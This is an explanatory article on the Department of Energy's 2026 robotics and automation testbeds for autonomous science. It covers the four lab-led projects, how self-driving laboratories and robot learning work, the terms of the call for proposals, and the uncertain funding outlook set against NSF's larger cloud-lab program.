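# The US Department of Energy's $30 million robotics testbeds for autonomous science

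## What the Department of Energy selected, and the basic concepts

The US Department of Energy (DOE) owns a network of national laboratories that house some of the country's largest X-ray sources, particle accelerators and supercomputers. On October 8, 2026, its Office of Science selected four projects, each led by a different national laboratory, to build testbeds for laboratory robots. These testbeds are physical or simulated settings where engineers can develop robots that carry out experiments and measure how well the robots perform. DOE plans to spend $30 million, of which $2 million is fiscal 2026 money, according to its May call for proposals, *Robotics and Automation Testbeds for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026). The rest depends on future budgets.

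The four projects, as DOE described them in the Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Four National Laboratory-Led Selections to Advance Robotics and Automation* (2026), are these:

- **MAESTRO** (Modular Autonomous Experimentation through Self-improving Testbeds for Robotic Operations). Argonne National Laboratory, in Illinois, will develop modular robotics that improves with use, and will test whether the improvements carry over to other instruments and laboratories.
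- **DART** (DOE AI Robotics Testbed to Generalize Autonomous Science). Brookhaven National Laboratory, in New York, will work out when a robot's autonomy is reliable, transferable and scientifically valid.
- **TRACE** (Testbed for Robotics and Autonomy in Connected Experiments). Oak Ridge National Laboratory, in Tennessee, will connect robots, instruments, software agents and computers through standard interfaces, so that other laboratories can reproduce and reuse the work.
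- **SPIRE** (in full, a "Source-to-Discovery Platform for Instrumentation, Robotics, and Embodied AI" for DOE's photon-science facilities). SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory, in California, will join sample-handling robots to detectors, accelerator controls and fast computing at X-ray and electron facilities.

The release has one paragraph on each project, covering only what the team intends to do. DOE says it wants more than "four impressive robotics demonstrations" and expects the projects to provide other laboratories with open software, reusable robot skills, benchmark tasks, datasets, trained models, safety practices and training material.

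On the same day, DOE announced a second, unrelated project called MAESTRO. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists it as a University of California, Irvine project on underground reservoirs for geothermal energy.

### Who is paying, and for what

A DOE national laboratory is a large research center that the federal government owns and, in most cases, an outside contractor runs. For example, a company called UChicago Argonne manages Argonne. DOE has 17 such laboratories, according to *Under Secretary Gil’s Letter to the Community*, by Darío Gil, DOE's under secretary for science. The Office of Science, the part of DOE that pays for basic research, is the largest single supporter of such research in the physical sciences in the United States.

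Within the Office of Science, the money comes from Advanced Scientific Computing Research (ASCR), the program responsible for applied mathematics, computer science and supercomputers. DOE's slides for applicants, *Robotics & Automation Testbeds for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), explain why a computing program is buying robots by describing ASCR's role as "the computing layer," meaning the simulations, the records, the computers beside the instruments and the software that coordinates an experiment. Much of the research is on these parts, though the robot arm also matters.

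Many of these instruments belong to user facilities. A user facility is a large instrument or computing center that outside scientists apply to use. Examples include the Advanced Photon Source at Argonne, which produces intense X-rays, and the X-ray laser at SLAC. Automated laboratories are beginning to open on similar terms. Stiffler (2026) reported in *New facility at Washington national lab will give researchers free access* that Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, in Washington State, has broken ground on a facility for studying microbes that will give researchers free access to automated tools.

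Teams visiting a user facility often have only a few days at an instrument, so a robot that keeps working through the night is very useful to them. But the next team brings different samples in different holders, so a robot that can handle only the previous team's samples is not much help.

### What DOE means by "Super Intelligence"

DOE's May call for proposals used the term "artificial intelligence," but its October announcements use "Super Intelligence (SI)." The new term refers to the same technology and comes from a September 29 executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order directs federal agencies to write SI in place of AI in official communications, and it defines SI as whatever US law already defines as artificial intelligence, according to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.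 It also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

The Department of Energy (DOE) defines "super intelligence" (SI) broadly. Its web page *What is Super Intelligence?* applies the term to "machine-based systems that can make predictions, recommendations, or decisions," which would include a spam filter. AI developers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities. The "SI agents" that DOE says TRACE will connect to robots are AI agents, which is the clearer term, and DOE is not claiming that they are smarter than people.

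### How a self-driving laboratory works

All four projects build on the idea of a self-driving laboratory, in which software chooses the next experiment from earlier results and machines carry it out. *Exploring Benchmarks for Self-Driving Labs using Color Matching* (Ginsburg, Hippe and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Argonne, describes a simple example in which machines mix cyan, yellow, magenta and black dyes until the mixture matches a target gray. The experiment is old by the standards of robotics and the mixture had no practical use, but every part of the loop is easy to see.

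1. **Propose a sample.** The software picks a recipe, that is, a volume for each of the four dyes. With no data yet, the first recipe is a random guess.
2. **Make it.** A robot arm on a rail carries a plastic plate with 96 small wells to a pipetting machine, which dispenses the dyes into a well and mixes them.
3. **Measure it.** The arm takes the plate to a webcam with a ring light. Image software finds the well in the photograph and reads its color.
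4. **Update the model.** The software adds the new recipe and its color to the data, and scores how far the color is from the target.
5. **Choose the next sample.** The software uses the scores to pick another recipe, and the loop starts again. It ends when the color matches or the supplies run out.

To score a color, the software needs a number for "how far." A digital image stores each color as three values, for red, green and blue, which usually run from 0 to 255. The target was (120, 120, 120), a middling gray. Ginsburg and colleagues charted their results as the ordinary straight-line distance between two points in this three-dimensional space:

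d = √((R − 120)² + (G − 120)² + (B − 120)²)

In an invented example, the first well measures (150, 110, 120). It is too red and slightly short of green, and its distance from the target is √(900 + 100 + 0), or about 31.6. If a later recipe gives (126, 112, 120), the distance falls to √(36 + 64 + 0) = 10. The software can rank the second recipe higher using only these distances, without any information about dyes.

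The solver is the part of the program that chooses the next recipes. The published results come from a genetic algorithm, which makes new recipes from old ones. It keeps the best recipe from the previous round. About a third of the new round are averages of two earlier recipes, another third are earlier recipes with random changes, and the rest are entirely new. The algorithm works from a list of recipes and scores, with hardly any model of how they are related. The team also tried Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model of how the result depends on the recipe and uses it to choose the next recipe to try, but this brought no systematic improvement on this task.

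The team ran the experiment seven times, with 128 samples each time. They varied the batch size, the number of samples the machines made before the solver received any results, from 1 to 64 in powers of two. Smaller batches generally took longer but ended closer to the target, because the solver had more chances to use earlier results. It had 127 chances with batches of 1 and only one with batches of 64. I wouldn't rely on the exact curve, though, because each batch size was run only once and a lucky first guess could shift the outcome.

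The longest run, with a batch size of 1, lasted 8 hours and 12 minutes. The machines completed 387 commands without human help, about three for each color, and produced a new color roughly every four minutes. Mixing took 5 hours and 10 minutes, and moving the plate back and forth over a few feet took the other 3 hours and 2 minutes.

Someone who knew exactly how the dyes combine could have calculated the recipe without a robot. Ginsburg and colleagues deliberately ignored that shortcut so that the task could stand in for harder problems where no formula exists. Argonne has since applied the same loop to such problems, including filtration membranes and antimicrobial peptides (small molecules that might work against drug-resistant microbes). Its undated feature *Inside Argonne’s push toward autonomous scientific discovery* says discovery could become tens to hundreds of times faster. According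 to the same article, the whole system is not yet faster than a human scientist, and its advantage for now is that the robot works while the scientists sleep.

### Scripts, and robots that adapt

In the color-matching runs, the recipes changed from round to round, but the arm repeated the same few movements. It picked up a plate at one known position and set it down at another, and a special mount on the camera stand kept that second position the same every time. This is fixed automation, in which a machine repeats a script that works as long as everything is where the programmer expected it to be. If someone had moved the plate a couple of centimeters to the side, the arm would probably have missed it.

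A robot that perceives and adapts would look for the plate, reach to its actual position, and try again if its grip slipped. The 2023 system had a little of this ability, but only in its camera software, which corrected for shifts in the camera's position using a printed marker and the round outlines of the wells.

A laboratory can be adaptive in choosing experiments but rigid in carrying them out. The Department of Energy's call largely addresses this rigidity. Its stated motivation is "embodied operational intelligence," the department's term for the ability of robots to acquire and refine laboratory skills from structured tasks, human demonstrations and data. One approach it suggests is to start with a large model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements, then adapt it with a small number of laboratory examples.

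At Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, teaching a robot to move a beaker across a bench used to take a software engineer months of programming, according to Labcompare's *In 5 Years, Federal Lab Wants AI to Influence Every Experiment*. Now the director of the lab's robotics center can type an instruction in plain language and a robot arm carries it out. This flexibility makes the robot less predictable, because an engineer can check a script line by line before it runs but cannot do the same for movements the robot works out on the spot.

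### Other terms

Argonne's Rapid Prototyping Lab, where the color matching took place, is an example of a *testbed*. Researchers there try out machines with water or other nontoxic chemicals before moving them to laboratories that handle the real materials. Mistakes do little harm, and the team can repeat a test as often as it likes.

*Embodied AI* is AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a robot, unlike a chatbot that suggests a recipe. For example, an embodied system might sense how hard it is pressing on a vial and ease off. The University of Texas at Austin is developing force-aware robotic assistants for laboratory work, according to *UT Computer Science Wins DOE Genesis Mission Award to Bring Autonomous Robotics* (Davidson, 2026).

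A *robot skill* is a reusable unit of robot behavior, such as "move the plate from the camera to the pipetting machine," which the arm at Argonne used for every batch. *Transfer* means using a skill or method on a robot, instrument or site other than the one it was developed on. For example, the plate-moving skill would transfer if it worked on another manufacturer's arm at Oak Ridge.

The terms *digital twin* and *world model* both concern prediction and are easy to confuse. A digital twin is a simulation of one particular physical system, kept up to date with data from that system. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which is building a fusion device called SPARC, leads a DOE project to make a digital twin of the device and use it to simulate and improve operations. In a chemistry laboratory, a twin might track a pump that has begun to deliver 2% less liquid than its setting, and correct the simulated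 experiment to match. A world model learns from experience, possibly across many setups, to predict what will happen if a robot takes a given action. A robot about to tilt an open vial could use one to predict a spill and choose a smaller angle. Engineers can use digital twins and world models together.

*Orchestration* is the software that orders and coordinates the steps of an experiment across robots, instruments and computers. In the color-matching system, a single program sent each command to the right machine, called the solver when the photograph was ready, and had the dye reservoirs refilled when they ran low.

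The same program kept a partial *provenance record*, a log of what was done to a sample and its data, by which machine and software version, and when. It stored the start and end time of every step and published the colors, the scores and the original photographs. If the ninetieth color looked wrong, a researcher could check whether the camera had misread the well or the pipetting machine had just been refilled.

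*Edge computing* means processing data beside the instrument when sending it to a distant computer would take too long. SPIRE will need it because the Department of Energy expects decisions at its facilities on timescales from microseconds to hours. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 meters in a microsecond, so a computer more than about 100 meters away cannot return an answer in that time, however fast it is. A detector that has only a microsecond to keep or discard an X-ray image therefore needs its processor nearby.

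## What the call for proposals asked for

The four projects came from a lab call, a request for proposals in which only DOE's national laboratories may apply as the lead institution. DOE issued this call, LAB 26-3601, on May 14, 2026. It followed a round of robotics awards that DOE made in December 2025 as part of the Genesis Mission, a much larger program.

### The Genesis Mission and the December 2025 awards

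President Trump launched the Genesis Mission on November 24, 2025, through Executive Order 14363 (Federal Register, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, 2025). DOE leads the program, which aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade (Department of Energy, 2025). By July 2026, the federal government had committed $5 billion to it, and DOE had picked 278 projects in a separate competition (Nuclear News, *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects*, 2026).

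The Genesis Mission order gave DOE 240 days to review which robotic laboratories could run experiments directed by AI, according to the American Nuclear Society's *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission*. That deadline fell on July 22, 2026, two days before proposals for the testbeds were due.

The December awards totaled more than $320 million, most of it for shared AI models and scientific data. They included 14 projects in robotics, automated laboratories and the autonomous control of large experiments, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025). It is hard to tell exactly which projects these were, because the award list published by the DOE Office of Science has 31 entries with no group labels, and only ten are recognizably about robots or automated laboratories. Four of those ten are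 the same automated biology project, listed once for each participating laboratory. Argonne, Brookhaven and Oak Ridge each have their own robotics project among the ten. SLAC has none, though it could have one that the list leaves out.

### The timetable

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| May 14 | DOE issues the call |
| May 26 | DOE holds a webinar for applicants |
| May 28 | Deadline for letters of intent |
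| June 22 | Deadline for DOE's replies to the letters |
| July 24 | Deadline for full proposals |
| September 30 | Date by which DOE expected to finish choosing |
| October 8 | DOE announces the four selections |

Each laboratory's letter of intent was due two days after the webinar and could describe the research in no more than three pages. The Department of Energy (DOE) reserved the right to rank the letters and discourage weaker applicants from submitting a proposal. The others then had about a month to complete a proposal of up to 20 pages. DOE warned that submitting a machine-generated narrative could count as research misconduct.

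### Why DOE wants robots

At the webinar, Kapoor (2026), DOE's technical contact for the call, explained the reasoning behind it in *Robotics & Automation Testbeds for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*. Kapoor argued that scientific discovery often has to wait for physical work, because someone has to prepare the sample, load it and reset the instrument before there is anything to analyze.

In the longest run of Argonne's color-matching experiment, for example, mixing dyes and moving the plate took up all the time, so a faster computer would have saved almost none. Better software could have helped only by finding the right gray in fewer samples.

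Kapoor said robots could make experiments easier to reproduce and to move between laboratories, work for long periods, and take over repetitive and "contact-rich" tasks. Screwing a cap onto a vial, for example, is contact-rich because the robot has to press and turn at once, and a slight misalignment jams the thread. Kapoor also said robots could help with old equipment. Many instruments have doors and knobs made for human hands and can't be controlled by computer, and a robot that can turn the knob may be cheaper than a new instrument.

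The Department of Energy calls its long-term vision an "instrument of instruments," in which robots, instruments and AI work together through many rounds of an experiment. Its Advanced Scientific Computing Research (ASCR) program is responsible for the computing layer. This role doesn't explain how ASCR would get a robot from a research group's bench to a working X-ray source.

### The testbed ladder

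ASCR has a division called Advanced Computing Technologies for this kind of problem. It takes new technology through three stages. Kapoor plotted these stages against time and "technology readiness level," a standard engineering scale from 1 (a basic principle) to 9 (a system proven in regular use).

1. **Pathfinding testbed.** Researchers quickly try out several approaches with companies and universities, to find out which ones suit the job.
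2. **Advanced prototype.** Engineers develop a promising approach until its hardware and software are ready for larger use.
3. **Technology scaling testbed.** The team builds the system at the scale of a user facility and evaluates it there.

Suppose a laboratory needs a robot that can pick up fragile crystals. In the first stage, three groups might try a suction cup, a pair of metal fingers and a soft rubber gripper. If the soft gripper broke the fewest crystals, engineers would spend the second stage making it run unattended for weeks. In the third, they would install it at an X-ray instrument, where visiting teams would use it on crystals its designers had never seen.

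Kapoor's diagram shows three pathfinding testbeds but only one prototype and one scaling testbed, so DOE seems to expect that many early ideas will go no further. The division already treats other technologies this way. In March 2026, *Advanced Scientific Computing Research (ASCR)* (Finkel, 2026) listed "Robotics Testbed Pilots" in the same group as ASCR's quantum computing testbeds, which outside researchers can already use.

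The slides place LAB 26-3601 on this ladder, and the Department of Energy wrote in the call that it expected to invest at all three levels. Its October descriptions of the winning projects do not give their levels. SPIRE looks closest to the top level because its team plans to demonstrate autonomy at working X-ray and electron facilities. MAESTRO will have a central robotics "sandbox," which sounds like an earlier stage, but also "proving grounds" closer to real science.

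### How the robots would learn

DOE wants robots to gain "embodied operational intelligence" in three ways. The first is structured task design, in which people break the work into steps whose results a machine can check, such as "the vial is upright in slot 4." Second, people can demonstrate a task, or supervise the robot and take over when it goes wrong. Third, software can use data from earlier attempts to improve later ones.

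The Department of Energy named a few learning methods as examples and let applicants choose. It did not describe how the methods work, so the explanations here draw on general robotics and do not describe what the four teams will do.

*Imitation learning* trains a robot to copy a person. An operator steers the robot through a task, such as placing a vial in a rack, perhaps 50 times and with the vial in a slightly different position each time. A computer records the camera images and other sensor readings at every moment, along with the operator's command. Training then adjusts a model until its commands closely match the operator's. In a simple version, it makes this sum as small as possible:

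Σ ‖f(oₜ) − aₜ‖²

Here oₜ stands for the sensor readings at moment t, aₜ for the operator's command and f(oₜ) for the model's command. The sum is zero if the model copies the operator perfectly. After training, the robot works without the operator, feeding new readings into the model many times a second.

Small errors build up. If the robot tilts the vial slightly, it may face a situation that none of the demonstrations covered, and its next command is likely to be worse. A common remedy is for the operator to take over at that point, correct the mistake and add the correction to the training data. Argonne and its partners have built a remote-controlled robot hand that lets the operator feel the forces on it, and Finkel says the demonstration data it produces is one of its main benefits.

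A *vision-language-action model* turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Developers usually start with a model that has learned from a huge number of images and texts, so it can connect the words "the vial with the blue cap" to the right part of a picture. They then train it on recordings of robots at work, each paired with an instruction. If the instruction is "put the vial with the blue cap in the rack," the model might output a movement of two centimeters to the left. The robot makes the movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the model produces the next movement.

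This lets users change the task by changing the sentence. But a model that has learned mostly from robots in kitchens and warehouses may be of little use with a delicate X-ray sample holder, so it will probably need some laboratory training.

*Few-shot learning* keeps that extra training small. Engineers take a model that already has general skills and adjust it slightly, using perhaps 10 or 20 demonstrations of the new task. They then test it with the vial in new positions and add demonstrations where it fails. Keeping the number small matters in a laboratory because each demonstration can use up instrument time or a rare sample.

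An engineer could combine the methods, for example by recording 20 demonstrations in the laboratory and using imitation learning to adapt a vision-language-action model to them.

Even then, the robot would have to become very reliable. Suppose each learned action works 99% of the time and any failure requires a person's help. The color-matching run needed 387 commands. If each had that success rate, independently of the others, the chance of completing the run without help would be 0.99³⁸⁷, or about 2%. With a success rate of 99.9%, it would be about 68%. A robot can therefore do well in a demonstration and still be unable to work overnight without help, which helps explain why DOE's suggested performance measures include the average time between human interventions.

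### Who could apply

Only DOE's national laboratories could lead a proposal, including those of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons. Each laboratory could lead only one proposal but could join any number of others. A proposal could contain up to three "thrusts," each a distinct testbed with its own leader. According to Kapoor, laboratories that already had money for related work could also apply.

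Every thrust had to include at least one collaborator from outside the DOE laboratories, and a company as either a paid collaborator or an adviser. The company had to make a substantial contribution, such as integrating hardware with software, helping to standardize interfaces or planning how the technology would reach users, according to the DOE Office of Science's *DOE Announces 2026 Lab Call on Robotics and Automation Testbeds* (2026). DOE also would not supplement investments that companies were already making. These conditions make sense if other laboratories are to reuse the results, since most will buy their robots from companies. DOE's October descriptions of the four projects do not name the partners.

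One of the questions for reviewers was whether the proposal stated a scientific hypothesis. A testbed proposal can include one, though it is a slightly odd thing to ask of infrastructure. For example, a team might hypothesize that a skill learned on one robot arm will work on a different arm after 20 new demonstrations, and use the testbed to find out.

### What was in scope and what was not

Applicants could work on one or more of six areas:

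- modular designs in which robots, sensors and instruments connect through standard interfaces
- digital twins and other simulations for rehearsing tasks
- systems for recording sensor data in a form suitable for training robots
- safety tests under realistic hazards, such as radiation, chemicals or heat
- standard tasks and measurements for comparing robots
- training for the people who will operate them

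The Department of Energy also listed seven kinds of work it would not fund. Three of these exclusions reveal a good deal about what the department wants.

DOE ruled out projects that mainly served a single scientific application and had no wider use. A robot that could make only one battery material would not qualify, however valuable the material. DOE wants the projects to produce equipment and methods that scientists in other fields can also use.

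Software-only AI was out of scope unless the team tested it on physical robots or designed it together with them. DOE's definition of a testbed allows a simulated one, so a team may use a simulation for practice, but it cannot rely on simulation alone. Simulations often get friction, liquids and flexible materials slightly wrong, so software that handles vials reliably in simulation may still drop them in a lab.

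DOE also excluded pure teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot from a distance. Teleoperation can keep people away from radiation, but it still occupies an operator the whole time the robot is working. DOE would accept it as a step toward autonomy, which fits with its interest in human demonstrations, because steering a robot can produce training data for one that later works alone.

The remaining exclusions mostly keep the money for laboratory robotics. They rule out projects without a substantial robotics testbed, and robots for medicine, farms, warehouses or homes that would be no use in DOE's science. They also rule out routine equipment upgrades and commercial rollouts with no new capability to test, and work on cybersecurity, networks or facility management that is not centered on a robotic experiment.

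In choosing the winners, the Department of Energy (DOE) gave priority to reusable infrastructure, transfer between instruments or laboratories, robots that learn, and links with AI and advanced computing. It also wanted projects that complemented one another. The call's merit criteria applied to each proposal separately, but DOE could consider the balance of its research afterward. DOE had expected to make two or three awards but made four. It describes them as connected stages of the same work, from developing robot capabilities to using them at a working facility.

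## How much money there is and when it arrives

DOE is providing $2 million of the planned $30 million, or 6.7%, from fiscal 2026 funds. The other $28 million depends on budgets that Congress had not yet passed when DOE announced the selections.

### How DOE pays for a multi-year project

The US government's fiscal year runs from October 1 to September 30 and is named for the calendar year in which it ends. Congress decides each year how much DOE may spend, so for a project lasting several years, DOE often announces a planned total and pays it in installments. The first installment comes from money Congress has already approved, and the later ones depend on later budgets.

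DOE warned applicants in May that the $30 million was "subject to appropriations." Suppose it plans to give a laboratory $9 million over three years and pays $3 million in the first. If Congress then cuts the program by 20%, DOE could take money from something else to pay the full $3 million in the second year, pay $2.4 million and ask the laboratory to do less, or end the project early. The laboratory would have no right to the missing $600,000, because the $9 million was only a plan.

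DOE could remove the uncertainty by setting aside all $30 million at the start, but the money would then come out of a single year's budget, leaving less for everything else.

DOE is using fiscal 2026 money, although that year ended on September 30, eight days before the announcement. Congress normally lets the Office of Science keep its money until it is spent, so a laboratory can use fiscal 2026 funds well into fiscal 2027.

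### Dividing $30 million by four

In May, the Department of Energy expected to make two or three awards, each worth $3 million to $5 million a year for three years. That range fits a $30 million total, but four awards at those rates would cost at least $36 million.

| Number of awards | Each award, per year | Total over three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $5 million (highest planned rate) | $30 million |
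| 3 | $3 million (lowest planned rate) | $27 million |
| 4 | $3 million (lowest planned rate) | $36 million |
| 4 | $2.5 million (equal split) | $30 million |

The last row is an assumption. DOE's descriptions of the projects give no amount for any laboratory, and an equal split could easily be wrong, because a team that has to buy several robots will need more money than a team that mostly writes software and tests. DOE may also have chosen shorter projects. At $3 million a year each, four projects would use up $30 million in two and a half years.

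The average award is $7.5 million. At the lowest rate in the call, each project would have received $9 million over three years. So DOE will have less to spend per project than it planned, unless it adds money later.

As a round number for illustration, assume a full-time researcher costs a laboratory $400,000 a year, including overheads. With $2.5 million a year, the laboratory could pay six people and have $100,000 left for everything else, including robots, sensors and any outside partners. The projects will probably have to rely heavily on equipment the laboratories already own.

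If DOE split the first $2 million equally, each laboratory would get $500,000, enough to pay the same six people for about two and a half months.

### Why the first payment is so small

DOE is providing $2 million from fiscal 2026, a fifth of the $10 million that each of three equal yearly payments would have been. First payments are often smaller than an equal share because teams need time to hire people and order equipment, but this one is very small even so.

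The innocent explanation is that DOE started late. Congress did not finish the fiscal 2026 budget on time, and President Trump signed the part that covers DOE on January 23, 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026). DOE then took nearly four more months to issue the call, and proposals were not due until July 24. The fiscal year was over or nearly over by the time DOE chose the winners, so the teams could not have spent much before it ended. By then, ASCR had probably promised most of its 2026 money to other work.

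DOE may also have had a practical reason to pay even a little from fiscal 2026. When Congress has not agreed on a new budget, it usually passes a stopgap law that lets agencies keep spending at the previous year's level but restricts them from starting new activities. A project may be easier to continue if it already has some of the previous year's money, though it is only a guess that this influenced DOE.

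The worrying explanation is that DOE had only $2 million to spare and chose four projects in the hope that Congress would provide the rest. DOE could also have started late, and the remaining $28 million is uncertain whatever the reason.

The size of the next payment should help explain why the start was slow. A three-year project that began in October 2026 would run until the fall of 2029. If DOE pays the remaining $28 million from its fiscal 2027 and 2028 budgets, that comes to $14 million a year, or an average of $3.5 million for each laboratory. If it also uses fiscal 2029 money, that comes to about $9.3 million a year. A payment of roughly that size soon after Congress passes a full-year budget would suggest that the slow start was mostly a matter of timing. If DOE gets as large a budget as it asked for and again pays only $2 million, that would suggest that the projects are a low priority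 or that DOE promised too much.

We could infer much less from a delay under a stopgap funding bill, because DOE would have reason to hold back money for any project until it knew its annual budget.

### What DOE asked for in fiscal 2027

DOE's budget request somewhat supports the innocent explanation. The department asked for $1,104.4 million for ASCR in fiscal 2027, $11.9 million (about 1%) less than in 2026, according to DOE Office of Science's *Advanced Scientific Computing Research*. But it asked for 18% more for Advanced Computing Technologies, the division behind the robotics call, which would raise that division's budget from $120.6 million to $142.2 million.

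For 2026, the request lists testbeds for quantum computers and quantum networks. For 2027, it adds AI, robotics and neuromorphic computing (hardware loosely modeled on the brain), and mentions new ways of training robots and a network of automated laboratories across DOE. So DOE was planning to put more into robotics in 2027 before it issued the call, which makes a small payment in 2026 less surprising.

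The request gives no separate amount for robotics. Ten million dollars a year for the four projects would be 7% of the division's proposed budget but nearly half of the $21.6 million increase. The same budget must also cover quantum research centers, microelectronics, graduate fellowships and partnerships with computer makers. In explaining the increase, the DOE Office of Science says it will prioritize AI, high-performance computing and quantum technology, but does not mention robots.

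Elsewhere in ASCR, funding for applied mathematics would fall by 22%, and funding for computer science research by 41%. DOE says this is partly because it would combine some projects and move others to a department-wide AI program. If Congress rejects those cuts without adding to ASCR's total, the money for robots could shrink.

### Where the budget stands in Congress

The House bill would give ASCR about $1.18 billion, $59 million more than in 2026 and $71 million more than DOE requested, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). But for DOE as a whole, House appropriators recommended $50.4 billion, less than the $54.5 billion requested, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development*.

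ASCR may need some of its extra money for other work. DOE requested $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, most of it shifted from the Office of Science. The House bill provides nothing for the new office, according to the House Science Committee. If ASCR has to keep work that DOE meant to move there, it will have less of the additional $71 million to spend on the robots.

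The House Appropriations Committee says its bill increases support for high-performance computing, quantum computing and AI, including the Genesis Mission. That leaves DOE ample room to fund the testbeds but does not require it to. By June 22, the House had scheduled a debate on the bill, and members had proposed amendments on data centers and energy costs (Picon, 2026, *House sets action on Energy-Water, other spending bills*).

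The Senate Appropriations Committee followed on November 12 with the text of its own fiscal 2027 bill, more than a month after DOE announced the robotics projects. The committee's release (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026) gives no figure for ASCR. The House and Senate still have to agree on a single bill before the president can sign it.

For now, DOE is relying on stopgap funding. On September 1, the House voted 370 to 48 for a Senate-passed bill that would keep funding at current levels until December 11, according to Kapur (2026) in *House votes to pass short-term funding bill and prevent a shutdown*. Roll Call's *Funding extension clears House, avoiding shutdown threat* (2026) reported the same day that President Trump was expected to sign it. Congress put off negotiations over full-year funding until after the November elections. Tom Cole, who chairs the House Appropriations Committee,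 told reporters he wanted to finish all the spending bills by the end of the year but did not know whether that would be possible.

At current levels, the Advanced Computing Technologies division would have about $24 million for all its work in the 72 days from October 1 to December 11, if DOE spread the division's 2026 budget evenly over the year. The division would not get the increase DOE requested for 2027 until Congress passed a new budget, and another stopgap would probably extend the wait.

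At $10 million a year, the first $2 million would last 73 days. A team that started spending at that rate on October 8 would run out around December 20, nine days after the stopgap expires. New projects rarely start at full speed, so the money will probably last longer. But a laboratory that can't be sure of its next payment may put off hiring an engineer or ordering a robot arm, and a delay of a few months would be a serious loss in a three-year project.

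### A much larger program at the National Science Foundation

The National Science Foundation (NSF) is spending far more on automated laboratories. It has awarded $380 million to 20 teams over four years for a national network of "programmable cloud laboratories" that scientists can use remotely. The Astera Institute, a philanthropy that wants scientists to share data and results more openly, is adding about $20 million, for a total of roughly $400 million. NSF had planned to spend up to $100 million when it invited proposals in August 2025 (Ballard, 2025, *National Science Foundation announces new $100 million funding opportunity*).

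NSF's own contribution is almost 13 times DOE's planned total. Much of the difference comes from NSF funding more teams. The average NSF team will get $19 million, or $4.75 million a year, a little under twice the $2.5 million a year that each DOE project would get if the money were split equally. Penn State leads one of the larger NSF projects, and its $20 million over four years is two-thirds of what DOE plans to spend on all four testbeds.

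The two programs have different goals. NSF wants working laboratories that can run experiments for outside scientists. A researcher would send a program describing the experiment to a laboratory that might be hundreds of miles away and get data back. The network will cover fields from biotechnology to metals and electronics. Penn State's laboratory, for example, will make and study thin films, the very fine layers of material used in computer chips. The University of Maryland will run an automated laboratory for making biological medicines and expects it to serve 30 companies at first.

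DOE wants to learn how to make laboratory robots more capable and reliable, and to share the results with its other laboratories. A user of Penn State's laboratory mainly needs a good film, but for a DOE testbed, a ruined film could be a useful result if it showed why a robot that worked well on one instrument failed on another.

The difference is partly in emphasis. NSF also calls its network a test bed and expects the teams to develop new methods, while SPIRE is supposed to work at facilities that serve outside scientists. Some institutions are involved in both. Argonne, which leads MAESTRO, is one of Penn State's 20 partners, and NSF says several of its other teams include DOE laboratories.

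This overlap could help DOE's smaller program. NSF's laboratories will need robots that can handle unfamiliar samples and recover from mistakes, and they could test DOE's methods much more widely than $30 million would pay for. But the NSF teams will be building their own systems at the same time. If budget delays make DOE's software a year or two late, many teams may already have chosen something else.

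## MAESTRO at Argonne: robots that improve with use

During Argonne's color-matching runs, the software got better at choosing recipes, but the robot arm did not get better at moving plates. With MAESTRO, Argonne wants the physical handling to improve too. The Department of Energy describes the project as "modular, self-improving infrastructure for laboratory robotics." The team will combine digital twins, world models, reusable robot skills and safety mechanisms, and the robots will learn from their everyday work. AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, will coordinate the system.

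The team will use a central robotics sandbox and several "science-facing proving grounds" to test whether skills improve with use and transfer to other instruments, workflows and laboratories. DOE doesn't say where these sites will be, which sciences they will serve or who will lead the project.

Argonne National Laboratory says it already moves machines for automated experiments from its Rapid Prototyping Lab, if they do well there, to a working laboratory such as RAPID-200 for materials and chemistry or RAPID-350 for biology. It is unclear whether these labs will become part of MAESTRO. DOE says that TRACE will build on an existing Oak Ridge system, but it doesn't name an existing system as the starting point for MAESTRO.

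### How a robot can learn from its own work

DOE has not published MAESTRO's learning method. In robotics generally, a system that improves with use repeats a cycle like the one below. Suppose the robot's job is to screw caps onto vials.

1. **Record the attempt.** A computer saves the camera images, the forces on the gripper, every command, the type of vial and the software version.
2. **Label it as a success or failure.** A camera checks that the cap is straight. Another machine might tip the vial and weigh it to see whether it leaked. A person checks some of the labels.
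3. **Retrain.** Engineers train a new version of the skill on the successful attempts, plus any in which a person took over and fixed a mistake. They also update the world model.
4. **Test in simulation.** The new version caps thousands of virtual vials in the digital twin, where a collision breaks nothing.
5. **Test in the sandbox.** The new version caps real vials of water, taking turns with the old version.
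6. **Release or reject.** Engineers compare the results with a passing mark that they set beforehand. If the new version passes, they install it in one laboratory first and keep the old version in case they need to go back.

The world model can learn from failures as well as successes. In a simple version, training makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ ‖g(sₜ, aₜ) − sₜ₊₁‖²

Here sₜ is the state of the robot and vial at moment t, aₜ is the robot's action and g(sₜ, aₜ) is the model's prediction of the next state. A jammed cap is as useful for training as a good one, because both attempts record what followed the action. After training on enough jams, the model might predict that another quarter turn at the current angle will jam the thread. The robot could then back off and straighten the cap.

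Carnegie Mellon University's *Connecting autonomous laboratories to speed scientific advancement* describes a project to coordinate different automated laboratories, with Argonne as a partner. The researchers plan to have AI agents write the instructions for each laboratory's machines and practice in its digital twin before using the real equipment.

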